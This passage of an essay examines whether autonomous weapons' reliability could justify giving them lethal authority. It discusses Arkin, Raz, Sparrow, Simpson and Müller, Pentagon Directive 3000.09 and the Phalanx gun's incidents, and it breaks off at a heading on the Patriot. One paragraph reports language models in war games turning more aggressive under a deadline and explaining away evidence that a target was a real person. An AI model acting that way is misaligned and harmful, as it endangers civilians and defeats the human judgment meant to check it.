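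Driving statistics wouldn't show what share of the people a weapon flags as fighters are civilians. That share depends on how many fighters are in the crowd and how often the system mistakes a civilian for one, and driving measures neither. Driving records also mostly miss false alarms. When a car's software detects a pedestrian who isn't there, the car brakes and usually nothing enters the crash data. Engineers can make a car safer by accepting more of these false alarms, but in a weapon that attacks people, a false alarm can kill a civilian. A fleet could therefore have an excellent crash record and a false-alarm rate that would be disastrous in a weapon.

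### A mistaken order to fire

Some soldiers argue that people should keep the decision to use lethal force because they can judge a situation in ways that a classifier cannot. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, bases this argument on an order he gave. In August 2009 he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, 20 hours into a firefight. Intercepted radio messages indicated that the enemy was tracking his patrol and closing in. His snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, but they fired on the wrong location and wounded two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his sight.

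Ramos accepts that AI might have helped that day by combining the sensor feeds and pointing out contradictions. He also thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse them. He objects to using them in close combat on the ground because "AI computes; it does not judge." A child crouching by a road, for example, could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and soldiers work out which by considering intentions, behaviour and social cues.

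His story is honest, but it does not support his conclusion very well. He had human judgment available, from an experienced leader and several trained observers, and all of it was wrong. The mistake was also about a fact, who was at that location, and involved no disagreement about values. Better sensors or a tracker on each Ranger might have prevented it. One incident also can't show how often people or machines make such mistakes.

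The example of the child is stronger. Very few of the children soldiers see are planting bombs, so a system that reacted to posture alone would mostly flag children who were playing. A soldier can wait, shout a warning or notice that the child's mother is calling. Whether a machine could learn to do this as well as a soldier is an open empirical question, and Ramos answers it more firmly than his evidence allows. A driving record provides even less evidence, since a car only has to avoid the child.

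### Arkin's case for machines

The roboticist Ronald Arkin draws the opposite conclusion from soldiers' mistakes. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), he argued that robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than people do. A robot does not have to protect itself, so it can hold fire until a target is confirmed, even if waiting gets it destroyed. It doesn't panic or want revenge for a dead friend. Arkin also thought robots could avoid the human habit of ignoring evidence that contradicts expectations, which may be what went wrong on Ramos's mountain.

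Ronald Arkin proposed a component called an ethical governor, which checks each planned attack against rules engineers wrote in advance and blocks any attack that breaks them. He argued that robots might do better than soldiers, though not perfectly, and has supported a moratorium on autonomous weapons until they can do better than soldiers.

Part of this argument is convincing. Frightened and exhausted soldiers shoot people they should not, and a machine that can risk holding fire has an advantage over a soldier who cannot. A governor could also reliably enforce clear prohibitions, such as a ban on attacking listed hospitals, as long as the list is correct and the drone's navigation is accurate.

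But the governor's decisions can only be as good as the information it receives. If the classifier labels a civilian as a fighter, the attack breaks none of the rules, and the governor allows it. Waiting doesn't always help, because a system can be confident and wrong, especially when an opponent is trying to deceive it.

Lack of emotion also has not given recent AI all the advantages Arkin hoped for. As far as anyone knows, language models do not fear deadlines, yet GPT-5.2 became far more aggressive in Payne's war games when it faced one. Mythos 5 explained away evidence that its target was a real person, which looks very much like the human habit Arkin wanted to avoid. These are general-purpose language models. A simple tank-hunting drone would not reason its way into an attack like that, but it also could not make the subtle distinctions Arkin wanted robots to make.

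His comparison works least well for proportionality. A person has to set the governor's limit on civilian harm, and if officers set it at 20 deaths, the machine will apply that limit every time. Some of the worst harm in war comes from orders that people gave calmly in offices. Soldiers may shoot too soon when they are frightened, but they may also refuse such orders. A weapon built to follow orders would carry them out more reliably.

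Arkin may be right that machines could break clear rules less often than soldiers do. That claim can be tested, but only by comparing machines with soldiers in the same situations.

### Weapons that attack only objects

Some autonomous weapons seem to avoid these difficulties. The Phalanx gun shoots at missiles approaching a ship, and nobody has to decide whether a missile is taking a direct part in the fighting. If there are no civilians nearby, there is nothing to weigh against saving the ship. The remaining question is whether the object is a missile, and testers can measure how often the gun classifies objects correctly.

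The gun's software contains no value judgments because people made them earlier. Designers decided that anything moving fast enough towards the ship was a fair target, and the crew decides when the danger to the ship justifies the risk to nearby aircraft. These decisions are easy because hardly any civilian object behaves like an attacking missile. Radars and tanks are nearly as clear, though attacking a lawful kind of target can still be wrong because of where it is, such as a radar on a school roof. Trucks are much less clear because armies and grocers both use them.

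A Russian drone strike in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 shows what can happen when the objects chosen as targets are mainly civilian. According to Ukrainian officials and experts cited by The Insider, operators sent the drone towards a particular petrol station, and in the last stretch it picked its own target using AI trained to recognise propane tanks. It failed to get round a building, exploded nearby and killed three civilians. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had caused without a human in the loop.

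Moffett (2026), in *Faster, not wiser*, says that treating all fuel canisters as targets is probably a war crime. If so, a drone that flew perfectly and hit a propane tank every time would have a perfect record at an unlawful task. The account of the drone comes from the Ukrainian side, and its developers may describe its purpose differently. If the account is accurate, the main wrong was the choice of target, which a count of the drone's recognition errors would not include.

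People can also make the value judgment when they choose the area a weapon will attack. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes an attack two years earlier in which ten autonomous Ukrainian drones hit a field near Bakhmut and killed at least two soldiers. The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said of the selected area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". Whoever chooses the area for such a weapon has to apply distinction and proportionality to everyone inside it before the launch.

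Leaving the judgment to the commander and the search to the weapon is reasonable if the commander knows the area and the attack comes soon. The commander's judgment becomes less reliable the longer the weapon searches. If there is a 2% chance each hour that civilians enter an empty area, the chance that some have entered rises from 2% after one hour to 38% after 24. The attacker must call off the strike if it becomes clear that the harm would be excessive, but a weapon that recognises only radars cannot detect a family sheltering beside one.

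A tank also has people in it, and they may be trying to surrender, so a weapon limited to attacking objects still requires some judgments about people, though fewer. The limit still makes a large practical difference, and the ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) calls specifically for a ban on autonomous weapons designed to attack people. Commanders can settle nearly all the questions of value in advance for a weapon that attacks missiles over open water, and trials can measure most of what is left. For a weapon that picks out armed men in a city, commanders would have to decide beforehand how to treat a shopkeeper with a rifle, a fighter carrying a wounded child and thousands of other cases on which their own officers disagree.

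## Whether being reliable is enough to be given authority

Suppose engineers solved every problem described so far, and everyone agreed that a certain weapon did less wrongful harm than soldiers do. According to premise 4, the weapon should then get the soldiers' authority. Most people accept this reasoning for cars, but many philosophers reject it for weapons, and some would do so even if the weapon never hit a civilian.

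A country at war might use two AI systems, one that drives ambulances at home and one that chooses whom to shoot at the front without a human approving each attack. Each year, the ambulances make 10,000 trips and wrongfully kill ten bystanders, while the weapon makes 10,000 attacks and wrongfully kills ten civilians. Human drivers and soldiers doing the same work each killed 20. The death rate is unrealistically high for ambulances, but equal numbers make the comparison simple. If reliability is enough to justify giving a system authority, anyone who accepts the ambulances must also accept the weapon.

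### Relying on something and trusting it

People rely on many things they do not trust. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier gave the example of Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock. If Kant had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them. Baier thought that trusting people means relying on their goodwill. Katherine Hawley argued in *Trust, Distrust and Commitment* (2014) that trusting people means relying on them to keep a commitment, and Kant had made no commitment to his neighbours to keep regular habits.

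On either account, patients can rely on the ambulance software but cannot trust it, because it has no goodwill and has made no commitments. Few patients would mind, especially if they trusted the people who run the ambulance service. So being impossible to trust is not enough to make a weapon unacceptable.

The difference between reliance and trust matters more in situations that the safety record does not cover. As *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* argues, a weapon is reliable only for a given task and user. A commitment is broader, because soldiers committed to sparing civilians will try to spare them even in situations nobody foresaw. But soldiers also break their commitments, and how often they do so is a question of fact.

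### Raz on legitimate authority

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz gave an influential account of when one party's judgment should replace another's. He thought a legitimate authority serves the people who obey it. It has authority over them if they would act better on the reasons they already have by following its directions than by judging for themselves. For example, a patient who wants to get well should take the dose her doctor prescribes rather than average it with her own guess.

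Raz applied this test area by area. The doctor has authority over doses but not over how the patient votes. A car with a perfect record would have authority only over driving, until somebody showed that its software also did better at something else. Raz also excluded matters in which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well. People would have no duty to marry the spouses a matchmaking program chose for them, even if it chose better than they would.

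The ambulance software passes Raz's test because paramedics already have reason to reach the hospital without killing anybody, and they do this better by letting the software drive. The weapon seems to pass too, since soldiers already have reason to attack only lawful targets.

Perhaps people must decide for themselves whether to kill. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, quotes Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, who thought that each use of force "requires that a human being should decide afresh". But people who choose their own spouses suffer most of the consequences themselves if they choose badly. If ten more civilians died each year because soldiers insisted on deciding for themselves, it would be hard to justify the soldiers' independence to those civilians.

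Raz's account is about directions that someone could follow, so it does not cover the people a weapon targets, who are shot rather than directed. The weapon also does not serve them, because it helps soldiers act on the soldiers' own reasons. Raz's test can therefore help settle whether the soldier or the machine should choose targets, but it cannot show that either may kill a particular person, which needs a separate justification. An enemy fighter may have lost the right not to be attacked, but civilians still have it, so an army must be able to justify the risk of killing them by mistake.

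### The charge of a double standard

Dombrovszki (2021), in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, makes the double-standard version of the argument in detail. It has three steps:

1. Almost every objection to autonomous weapons also applies to self-driving cars.
2. Philosophers do not think these objections rule out the cars.
3. Unless someone finds a morally relevant difference, the objections do not rule out the weapons either.

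Critics say that autonomous weapons would make wars easier to start, because the side that has them risks fewer of its soldiers. Dombrovszki replies that gunpowder, steam power and nuclear weapons also gave one side a sudden advantage, so the objection would apply to nearly all new military technology. Critics also worry that the weapons could malfunction or be hacked or stolen. He answers that cars have the same weaknesses and drive among civilians, while the weapons would operate only in "militarized zones".

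Human Rights Watch doubted in 2012 that autonomous weapons could tell civilians from fighters or judge proportionality. Dombrovszki thinks driving in a city is no easier. For example, a self-driving car has to understand a police officer directing traffic and decide whether it may exceed the speed limit by 10%. He also points out that it can be unclear who is responsible when a self-driving car kills somebody, yet philosophers treat this as a problem to solve for cars and as a reason to ban autonomous weapons.

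He concludes that we should either welcome both technologies or rule out both, and says he is not arguing for the weapons. Someone who agreed with him could therefore become stricter about cars. The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser, whose objection he discusses at length, are willing to be stricter. They would set a high bar for any AI that makes life-and-death decisions, and think it plausible that no system could meet it.

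Some of his replies are weak. His answer about starting wars compares autonomous weapons with other weapons, not with self-driving cars, which nobody thinks make wars more likely. The Russian drone that killed three people near a petrol station shows that autonomous weapons are also used near civilians. He was right that police signals are hard for cars, since Waymo had to recall its whole fleet over them, but learning to read those signals would not teach a car to recognise a fighter out of uniform. He also calls proportionality a computational task, although experts cannot agree on what answers a computer should give.

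An objection can also apply to two things but be serious for only one of them. Aspirin and chemotherapy both have side effects, but those of chemotherapy are severe enough that doctors don't prescribe it for minor illnesses. Still, Dombrovszki can fairly ask critics why their objections count for more against weapons, and they have proposed several answers.

### Killing as the purpose

Any death caused by a self-driving ambulance is a failure, but if an autonomous weapon kills 10,000 enemy fighters in 10,000 attacks, most of those deaths are intended. Purves and his colleagues gave this as one reason for treating cars and weapons differently. Cars have a peaceful purpose and would rarely make lethal decisions, while weapons would make them all the time.

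Dombrovszki replies that fighters are legitimate targets in war, so only accidental civilian deaths should count. The weapon's total is then ten, the same as the ambulance's. He adds that anyone who objects to the number of lethal decisions must say how many would be too many. He also says that in a just war the weapon's purpose is to protect innocent people and bring peace sooner.

His reply works only if the fighters are legitimate targets. On the traditional view, soldiers on both sides of a war may attack each other. Revisionists such as the philosopher Jeff McMahan argue that soldiers who fight for a just cause, such as defending their country from an invasion, keep their right not to be killed. If they are right and the country with the weapon is the invader, the weapon wrongfully kills 10,010 people a year, and making it more accurate would make it better at killing people who have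 done nothing to deserve it.

Human soldiers in an invading army would commit the same wrong, though some of them might refuse to fight. But on the revisionist view, even testers who knew exactly whom a weapon had killed would need to know whether the war was just to measure its rate of wrongful killing. The ambulance's count of ten does not depend on whether a war is just.

### Killing without moral reasons

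In their main argument, as Dombrovszki recounts it, Purves and his colleagues imagine a sociopathic soldier who does not enjoy hurting people but never regards the harm he would do as a reason not to act. His country is defending itself against an invasion, and he follows orders, attacks only fighters and keeps civilian harm proportionate. If we are still uneasy about sending him to war, they argue, we should be uneasy about an autonomous weapon, because it cannot act for moral reasons either. Just war theorists have traditionally required leaders to go to war for the right reasons, and Purves and his colleagues extend this requirement to every decision to kill.

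Dombrovszki doubts that ordinary soldiers need the right intentions. Commanders are responsible for their orders, so their good intentions may be enough. He also says that armies want weapons with no moral sense because such weapons follow orders precisely, and he calls their resemblance to a sociopath "not a bug, but a feature". This obedience is reassuring only if the orders are good.

Our unease about the sociopath may partly be a fear that he will break the rules as soon as it suits him, but in the thought experiment we assume he is reliable. Most patients would ride with an ambulance driver of the same character if he hit fewer people than any other driver. If we accept such a person as a driver but reject him as a soldier, we must think that killing people deliberately requires moral reasons in a way that driving does not.

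Many people think so, and the view is not silly. But it is hard to weigh against the lives of ten civilians a year. Purves and his colleagues accept that a weapon could outweigh their objection by being morally much better than soldiers in other ways, so even their argument might permit a weapon that halved the number of wrongful deaths.

### Who answers for a wrongful death

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asked whom we should hold responsible if an autonomous weapon did something we would normally call a war crime. In his example, a robot aircraft deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly shown they want to surrender. Its designers built it to learn from experience, so they could not predict what it would do. The commander who sent it could not control its choice, and we cannot meaningfully punish a machine. Sparrow concluded that nobody could fairly be held responsible.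 Because he thought someone must answer for killings in war, he argued that it would be wrong to use such weapons.

The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller think this excuses commanders too easily. Sparrow had compared the weapons to child soldiers, who are partly but not fully responsible for what they do. Simpson and Müller reply in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2015) that a warlord who arms children is plainly responsible for the people they kill. Likewise, it is negligent to give learner drivers a car and leave them unsupervised. An army that uses a weapon whose behaviour it cannot predict is responsible for the results. This is a good answer to Sparrow, and it fits Horowitz's condition that humans stay accountable for the use of force.

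But Simpson and Müller accept that for some deaths nobody would be to blame. Engineers have to build a bridge to a certain standard, and if the kind of rain expected once in 300 years sweeps it away, they may have done nothing wrong. Similarly, suppose a malaria drug is allowed to cause hallucinations in at most one patient in 1,000. One patient's hallucinations do not show whether the drug meets this standard, because that depends on how many other patients have them. If the drug meets it, the company is not to blame, although it may still owe the patient compensation.

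Simpson and Müller use "tolerance level" to mean how reliable a system ought to be. If one wrongful death in 1,000 attacks is the right level for the weapon, and the designers, regulators and commanders have all done their jobs, nobody is to blame for the ten civilians it kills each year. The same is true of the ten people the ambulances kill. In *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Müller (2020) adds that we do not assume somebody is responsible for every event.

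In practice, though, the family of someone killed by an ambulance can sue the ambulance service in their own country, and may get compensation even if nobody was to blame, while a family on the other side of a war usually has no such option. A government could reduce this difference by promising to pay for every wrongful death its weapons caused. Simpson and Müller think that holding someone legally liable for every failure might do much to reduce unjust deaths, because it would give armies and manufacturers an incentive to prevent them.

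Defenders also argue that autonomous weapons would make it easier to hold humans responsible for war crimes, as Müller does in *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News*. A weapon that recorded all its sensor data might provide better evidence than a soldier's memory, but only if the army that used it gave the recording to an investigator.

Dombrovszki describes a complication for the same-system version of the argument. An army might buy software written for self-driving cars and install it in an infantry vehicle without telling the programmers. It would be unfair to blame them for what the vehicle did, so responsibility would have to fall on whoever approved the new use.

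### Respect for the person killed

Thomas Nagel argued in *War and Massacre* (1972) that whatever we intentionally do to people, we must aim it at them as "subjects", with an attitude towards them and not just towards the situation. Sparrow and others have used this idea to argue that killing people by machine denies them respect. The weapon shoots people because they match a description, without understanding what a person is, whereas an ambulance that hits a pedestrian has not aimed at anybody. The objection therefore applies to the weapon but not the ambulance, even though their numbers are equal. It applies to killing the 10,000 fighters as well as the ten civilians, so reducing wrongful deaths does not answer it.

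Heller, a professor of international law, replies that the weapon only carries out rules that people gave it, so when it kills, a human has already decided to kill. Sparrow himself made a similar point in Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026). He doubted that the Russian drone at the petrol station was fully autonomous, because people had chosen to attack gas cylinders and chosen which petrol station to send it towards.

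In *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, a direct reply to Heller, Schwarz and Renic (2025) object that setting rules in advance is different from deciding to kill a particular person. Heller accepts that nobody can know beforehand every target the weapon will attack, but points out that soldiers have long used "reconnaissance by fire", in which they shoot into an area without knowing whom they might hit. Schwarz and Renic answer that those soldiers still understand what it means to kill someone.

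That is true, but it makes little difference to the people being shot at. An artillery crew that shells a wood may not know who is in it. If shelling the wood is compatible with respect, it is hard to see why using a drone that first checked for fighters would be less respectful. A critic could call the shelling disrespectful too, but would then be objecting to much of modern warfare. The political philosopher Leveringhaus similarly found that some of the arguments from responsibility, dignity and human agency do not distinguish autonomous weapons from established ones.

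Even philosophers who take this objection seriously admit that it is hard to explain. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins write that many people find the idea of being killed by such a weapon grotesque, but that critics have struggled to say why it should matter much whether a human or a machine does the killing. Paul Scharre, quoted in The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons and Decision Support Systems*, calls the argument from dignity "almost bizarre" because combatants have never granted their enemies a right to a dignified death.

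Simpson and Müller expect the sense of disrespect to fade. They note that Nagel thought convention partly determines what counts as an insult, and they compare robots to supermarket self-checkouts, which people disliked at first but got used to. This is the weakest of the replies. People can get used to things that are wrong. And if convention decides what is disrespectful, the convention that matters most is presumably that of the people the robots shoot, who may never get used to it.

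### Who gains from the risk

Most people whom an ambulance might hit could one day need one, but civilians on the other side of a war gain nothing from an enemy weapon's success. Simpson and Müller illustrate the problem with *The Wind in the Willows*. If only Toads have cars, Rats, Badgers and Moles bear the risk of Toads' driving and get nothing in return. A country that sends robots to fight protects its own soldiers, and may do so by shifting risk to foreign civilians.

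Simpson and Müller answer that we should compare the civilians' risk with the risk they would face from a human army, not with their risk in peacetime. If the weapon kills 10 civilians where soldiers would have killed 20, the civilians do gain. They are like villagers living below a dam, who are better off with it if it prevents more drownings than it is likely to cause by bursting.

A lower total is not enough, because it could come from sacrificing a few people for the rest. Simpson and Müller develop an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which 20 million people each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so we would expect 40 deaths. A government can choose between four policies:

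| Policy | New risk of dying | Expected deaths | Is anyone worse off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal cut | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 | No |
| Sacrifice of a few | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 | Yes, a million people |
| Unequal cut | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 | No |
| Larger equal cut | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 | No |

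The sacrifice causes fewer deaths than the first equal cut, but it makes a million people five times as likely to die for the benefit of others. The unequal cut reduces everyone's risk, though by different amounts. The larger equal cut would be fairer, but an army cannot achieve it with autonomous weapons because its soldiers can leave the battlefield while civilians cannot. Simpson and Müller think a good autonomous weapon would be like the unequal cut, and that civilians could reasonably accept it.

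They set two conditions for a tolerable error rate. The weapon must put foreign civilians at less risk than a human army would, and the risk must be as low as technology allows. They expect some weapons to meet both conditions, such as those used underwater or against tanks crossing a border. Their slogan is "Regulate; don't ban," but they do not claim that meeting the two conditions settles everything.

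*The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) accepts a lower standard. It argues that states have a duty to use autonomous weapons that merely match the average performance of human-controlled systems such as drones, because this would spare soldiers psychological harm and guilt. Those benefits are real, but they would go to soldiers while the risk to foreign civilians stayed the same, so Simpson and Müller's standard is easier to defend to the people at risk.

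It is also stricter than premise 4, because a machine can wrongfully kill fewer civilians per attack than soldiers do and still kill more in total. If the army makes 30,000 attacks a year instead of 10,000, because it no longer has to risk its soldiers, the weapon will wrongfully kill 30 civilians instead of the soldiers' 20. Ambulances don't have this problem, because making them safer does not increase the number of heart attacks. Heller thinks the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons is that they could make wars easier to start. He thinks critics understate this danger, because a weapon that kills fewer civilians gives a government one less reason to hesitate. He adds that most modern weapons have also made wars easier to start.

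The weapon could also reduce total civilian deaths while putting some civilians at greater risk. Suppose a million civilians live near the front, and 100,000 of them are farmers who carry long tools. Soldiers kill 20 civilians a year, two of them farmers. The weapon kills only ten, but eight are farmers, because it mistakes their tools for rifles. A farmer's yearly risk of being killed has risen from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 12,500, while everyone else's has fallen from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 450,000. An ambulance that often failed to detect wheelchairs would be unfair in the same way. If a safety record gave only the totals, both systems would seem to make everyone safer.

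The condition that risk must be as low as technology allows also requires comparing the weapon with alternatives other than soldiers. Suppose the country could have a person check each target the weapon proposed, and that together they would kill only four civilians a year. The weapon on its own is still safer than the soldiers, so under premise 4 it would get their authority. But it would fail Simpson and Müller's condition, because a safer arrangement is feasible. Being safer than the people it replaces therefore does not by itself justify giving a machine their authority.

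A human check is useful only if someone carries it out. Schwarz and Renic cite a report that operators using an American targeting system could approve as many as 80 targets an hour, which leaves 45 seconds for each. Sometimes a check is impossible because there is no time, as with an incoming missile, or because the operator has no link to the weapon. The case for giving AI lethal authority is strongest where a person could not add anything.

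### Flawed soldiers and ideal machines

Heller argues that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with imaginary soldiers who see accurately, think rationally, control their emotions and reliably do what they have decided to do. Real soldiers are tired, overconfident and inclined to see what they expect to see, and training removes only some of these faults. He denies that soldiers' compassion makes up for the rest, because stress and anger do more harm in combat than compassion does good. Like Arkin, he expects machines to comply with the laws of war better than people do, and he thinks it is only a matter of time.

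Schwarz and Renic reply that few critics think soldiers are good, and that Heller makes the opposite mistake by comparing flawed humans with an ideal machine. They found that one figure he cites, 94.78% accuracy in recognising objects, came from a company's own material. He also cites another company's claim to detect weapons with nearly 95% certainty, which they traced to a promotional video for a product meant for places such as shopping malls and hotels.

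This repeats the relevance assumption, using results from shopping malls instead of roads. Even if the detector worked as well in war, being wrong about one object in 20 would be a poor basis for lethal authority. Schwarz and Renic are right that such figures do not support Heller's confidence.

But this objection is to his forecast, so it would not apply to a weapon shown to do less harm than soldiers. Schwarz and Renic also hold that machines can never understand killing or belong to the human institution of law, which makes them "intrinsically evil as instruments of killing". If so, the country in the thought experiment should keep using soldiers and accept ten more civilian deaths a year. They doubt that anyone could work out the costs and benefits so neatly, which is reasonable for real wars. Heller complains that such objections would prohibit the weapons even if they did save civilians.

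Many people accept moral rules that lead to more deaths, such as the rule that a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five others with the patient's organs. But that rule protects the patient from being killed for other people's benefit. A rule against autonomous weapons would lead to the deaths of the ten civilians. It would protect the fighters only from being killed by a machine, and most of them would die anyway because soldiers would be trying to kill them. Anyone who defends the rule on principle has to explain why that protection justifies ten civilian deaths.

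### Which objections more data could answer

Much of the objection about risk could be tested with data. An army could measure how many civilians its weapons killed in total, whether some groups had become less safe, and how the weapons compared with a person and a machine working together. Trials in unfamiliar situations could also show whether a system without moral reasons behaves worse when its rules don't cover the case. Records of investigations and payments would show whether anybody is held responsible for wrongful deaths in practice.

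Data cannot establish whether a war is just, whether deliberate killing requires moral reasons, or whether people have a right not to be selected as targets by a machine. Even a weapon that never killed a civilian would select people to kill without understanding what it was doing. People who object to that have no reason to change their minds when trials go well, but their objection does not apply to a gun that shoots only at missiles.

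## What evidence from the use of force itself would have to show

An army that could not rely on a driving record would have to measure how often the weapon itself attacked the wrong people or objects, in conditions like those of its intended use and against opponents trying to fool it. To apply premise 4, it would also need to know how soldiers performed in the same conditions. The United States already has rules for testing autonomous weapons, and a few weapons have been firing automatically for decades.

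### What the Pentagon's tests must show

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It allows autonomous weapons but requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that this judgment can be about when, where and how to use the weapon, and does not require manual control of each attack.

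The directive requires tests to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The weapon must also finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator. Waymo's 271 million miles of driving don't meet any of these requirements, because no military adversary was trying to defeat the cars.

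The directive names adaptive adversaries, so it requires evidence about something closer to worst-case risk than average risk. But it specifies no failure rate or number of trials. It leaves Pentagon officials to set minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, and it defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels". Allowing some failures is sensible up to a point, since a weapon that never fired would be safe but useless. But because the directive doesn't say what level is acceptable, two testers could look at the same results and disagree about whether the weapon had passed.

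The directive defines an unintended engagement as force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to attack, including unacceptable harm to bystanders. This leaves another gap, because the definition excludes wrongful attacks that a commander did intend, such as one on a civilian petrol station. Lawyers or other officers have to catch those.

The Pentagon's rules on software updates to weapons are stricter than any that apply to Waymo's crash record. After the main operational tests, the Pentagon must keep collecting data and test any further change to check that it has not weakened a critical safety feature. Testers must also show that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct bad behaviour.

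### Senior review, exemptions and waivers

Three senior officials must also approve some autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the military puts them into use. A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or the enemy's expected countermeasures differ so much that the old approval no longer covers it. The directive therefore limits how far even a weapon's own record applies after such changes. In Ukraine, countermeasures can appear within two weeks, so a strict reading of the directive could require a new review that often. A broadly worded first approval would avoid this, but it would also cover situations that nobody had tested.

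Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review but must still be tested. One exemption covers weapons that defend bases or crewed ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they fire only at objects and an operator can intervene. The Phalanx qualifies, as would a laser that shoots down drones over a base. Another exemption covers similar defences for uncrewed vehicles. No exemption covers an autonomous weapon that selects people to attack.

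The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. The waiver clause does not mention the separate section on testing. Congress must receive notice of any waiver within 30 days, including its reason and duration, according to ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. The Pentagon must also report to Congress every year through 2029 on the autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed.

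It is hard to tell how demanding the senior review is in practice. The policy dates from 2012, but in March 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet required one, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Experts told Breaking Defense that the 2023 revision clarified the process without adding major new limits.

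### The update ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered another revision of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update it and required annual reviews. No new version seems to have been published by early December. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026), published on 23 September, still treated the 2023 version as in force. The Pentagon may have finished the update without announcing it, but outsiders cannot know what has changed until it publishes the text.

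The memorandum could lead to looser or tighter testing. It orders agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also to make sure that AI systems are reliable, robust and controllable. It defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, even outside the intended operating conditions. Most driverless cars can't do this. The memorandum also calls for standard methods of testing AI for national security and for a dedicated test range, if Congress provides the money.

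A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth to object to the haste. He warned that weaker reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that adversaries might trigger such incidents to get allied countries to restrict American bases. An opponent who fooled a weapon this way would do far more damage than one who only made it miss its target.

Congress may write its own rules. A draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June would put the review process and testing criteria into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The bill would also require weapons to record how they selected their targets, and would create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The repository would be especially useful because near misses are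 far more common than disasters, and testers can learn from them without anyone dying.

Retraining makes all these rules harder to apply. Wood and Hamilton point out that frequent retraining on new battlefield data improves AI weapons, but testing one version can take longer than building the next. They propose placing legal and military advisers inside weapons companies, so that review happens during development instead of at the end. This should catch some problems early. But the companies would decide when to consult the advisers, and even good advice would not reduce the number of trials needed to establish a low failure rate.

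### Legal reviews of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires countries to determine whether using a new weapon would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances". The United States has not ratified the protocol, but Wood and Hamilton note that it has reviewed the legality of its weapons as a matter of policy since 1974. Directive 3000.09 requires a preliminary legal review before an autonomous weapon's first senior approval and a full legal review before its second.

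Such a review determines whether the weapon can be used lawfully in the way its makers expect. A rifle passes easily, although a soldier can murder somebody with it. This review is enough for a rifle because a soldier decides whether to fire each shot. If the weapon selects targets itself, lawyers also need to know how often it will mistake a civilian for a fighter in the places where the army plans to use it. They depend on testers for that figure, and would have to reassess it if the army moved the weapon from a desert to a town. Countries do not have to publish their reviews, so outsiders usually cannot check them.

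### The Phalanx's record

The Phalanx gun has been on warships since 1980, and its best-known incidents show how little a long period of service can prove.

| Date | What happened | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| May 1987 | Two Iraqi missiles hit the USS *Stark* and killed 37 sailors | The crew had left the gun on standby |
| October 1989 | The USS *El Paso* shot down a practice drone, and bullets hit the USS *Iwo Jima* and killed an officer | The gun engaged the drone again as it fell, with another ship in the line of fire |
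| February 1991 | The gun on the USS *Jarrett* hit the battleship *Missouri* during an Iraqi missile attack | In automatic mode, it fired at a cloud of decoy material that the *Missouri* had released |
| June 1996 | The Japanese destroyer *Yūgiri* shot down an American aircraft that was towing a practice target | An officer gave the order to fire while the aircraft was still within the gun's reach |
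| January 2024 | The USS *Gravely* shot down a Houthi missile about a mile away | Nothing |

Four errors in more than 40 years cannot be turned into a failure rate without a measure of exposure equivalent to Waymo's miles. There seems to be no public count of how often the gun has fired in combat or how many hours it has spent in automatic mode near friendly aircraft. If it has faced only a handful of real missiles, its record is very weak evidence of how often it stops them. Its record of sparing friendly aircraft and ships is quite good if it has spent a million hours switched on among them.

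People contributed to several of these errors by choosing the wrong setting, giving the order at the wrong time or placing the ships badly. Testing the gun alone would have missed these mistakes. Withholding authority can also lead to deaths, as it did on the *Stark*, where the gun was on standby and could not protect the crew.

### The Patriot in 2003

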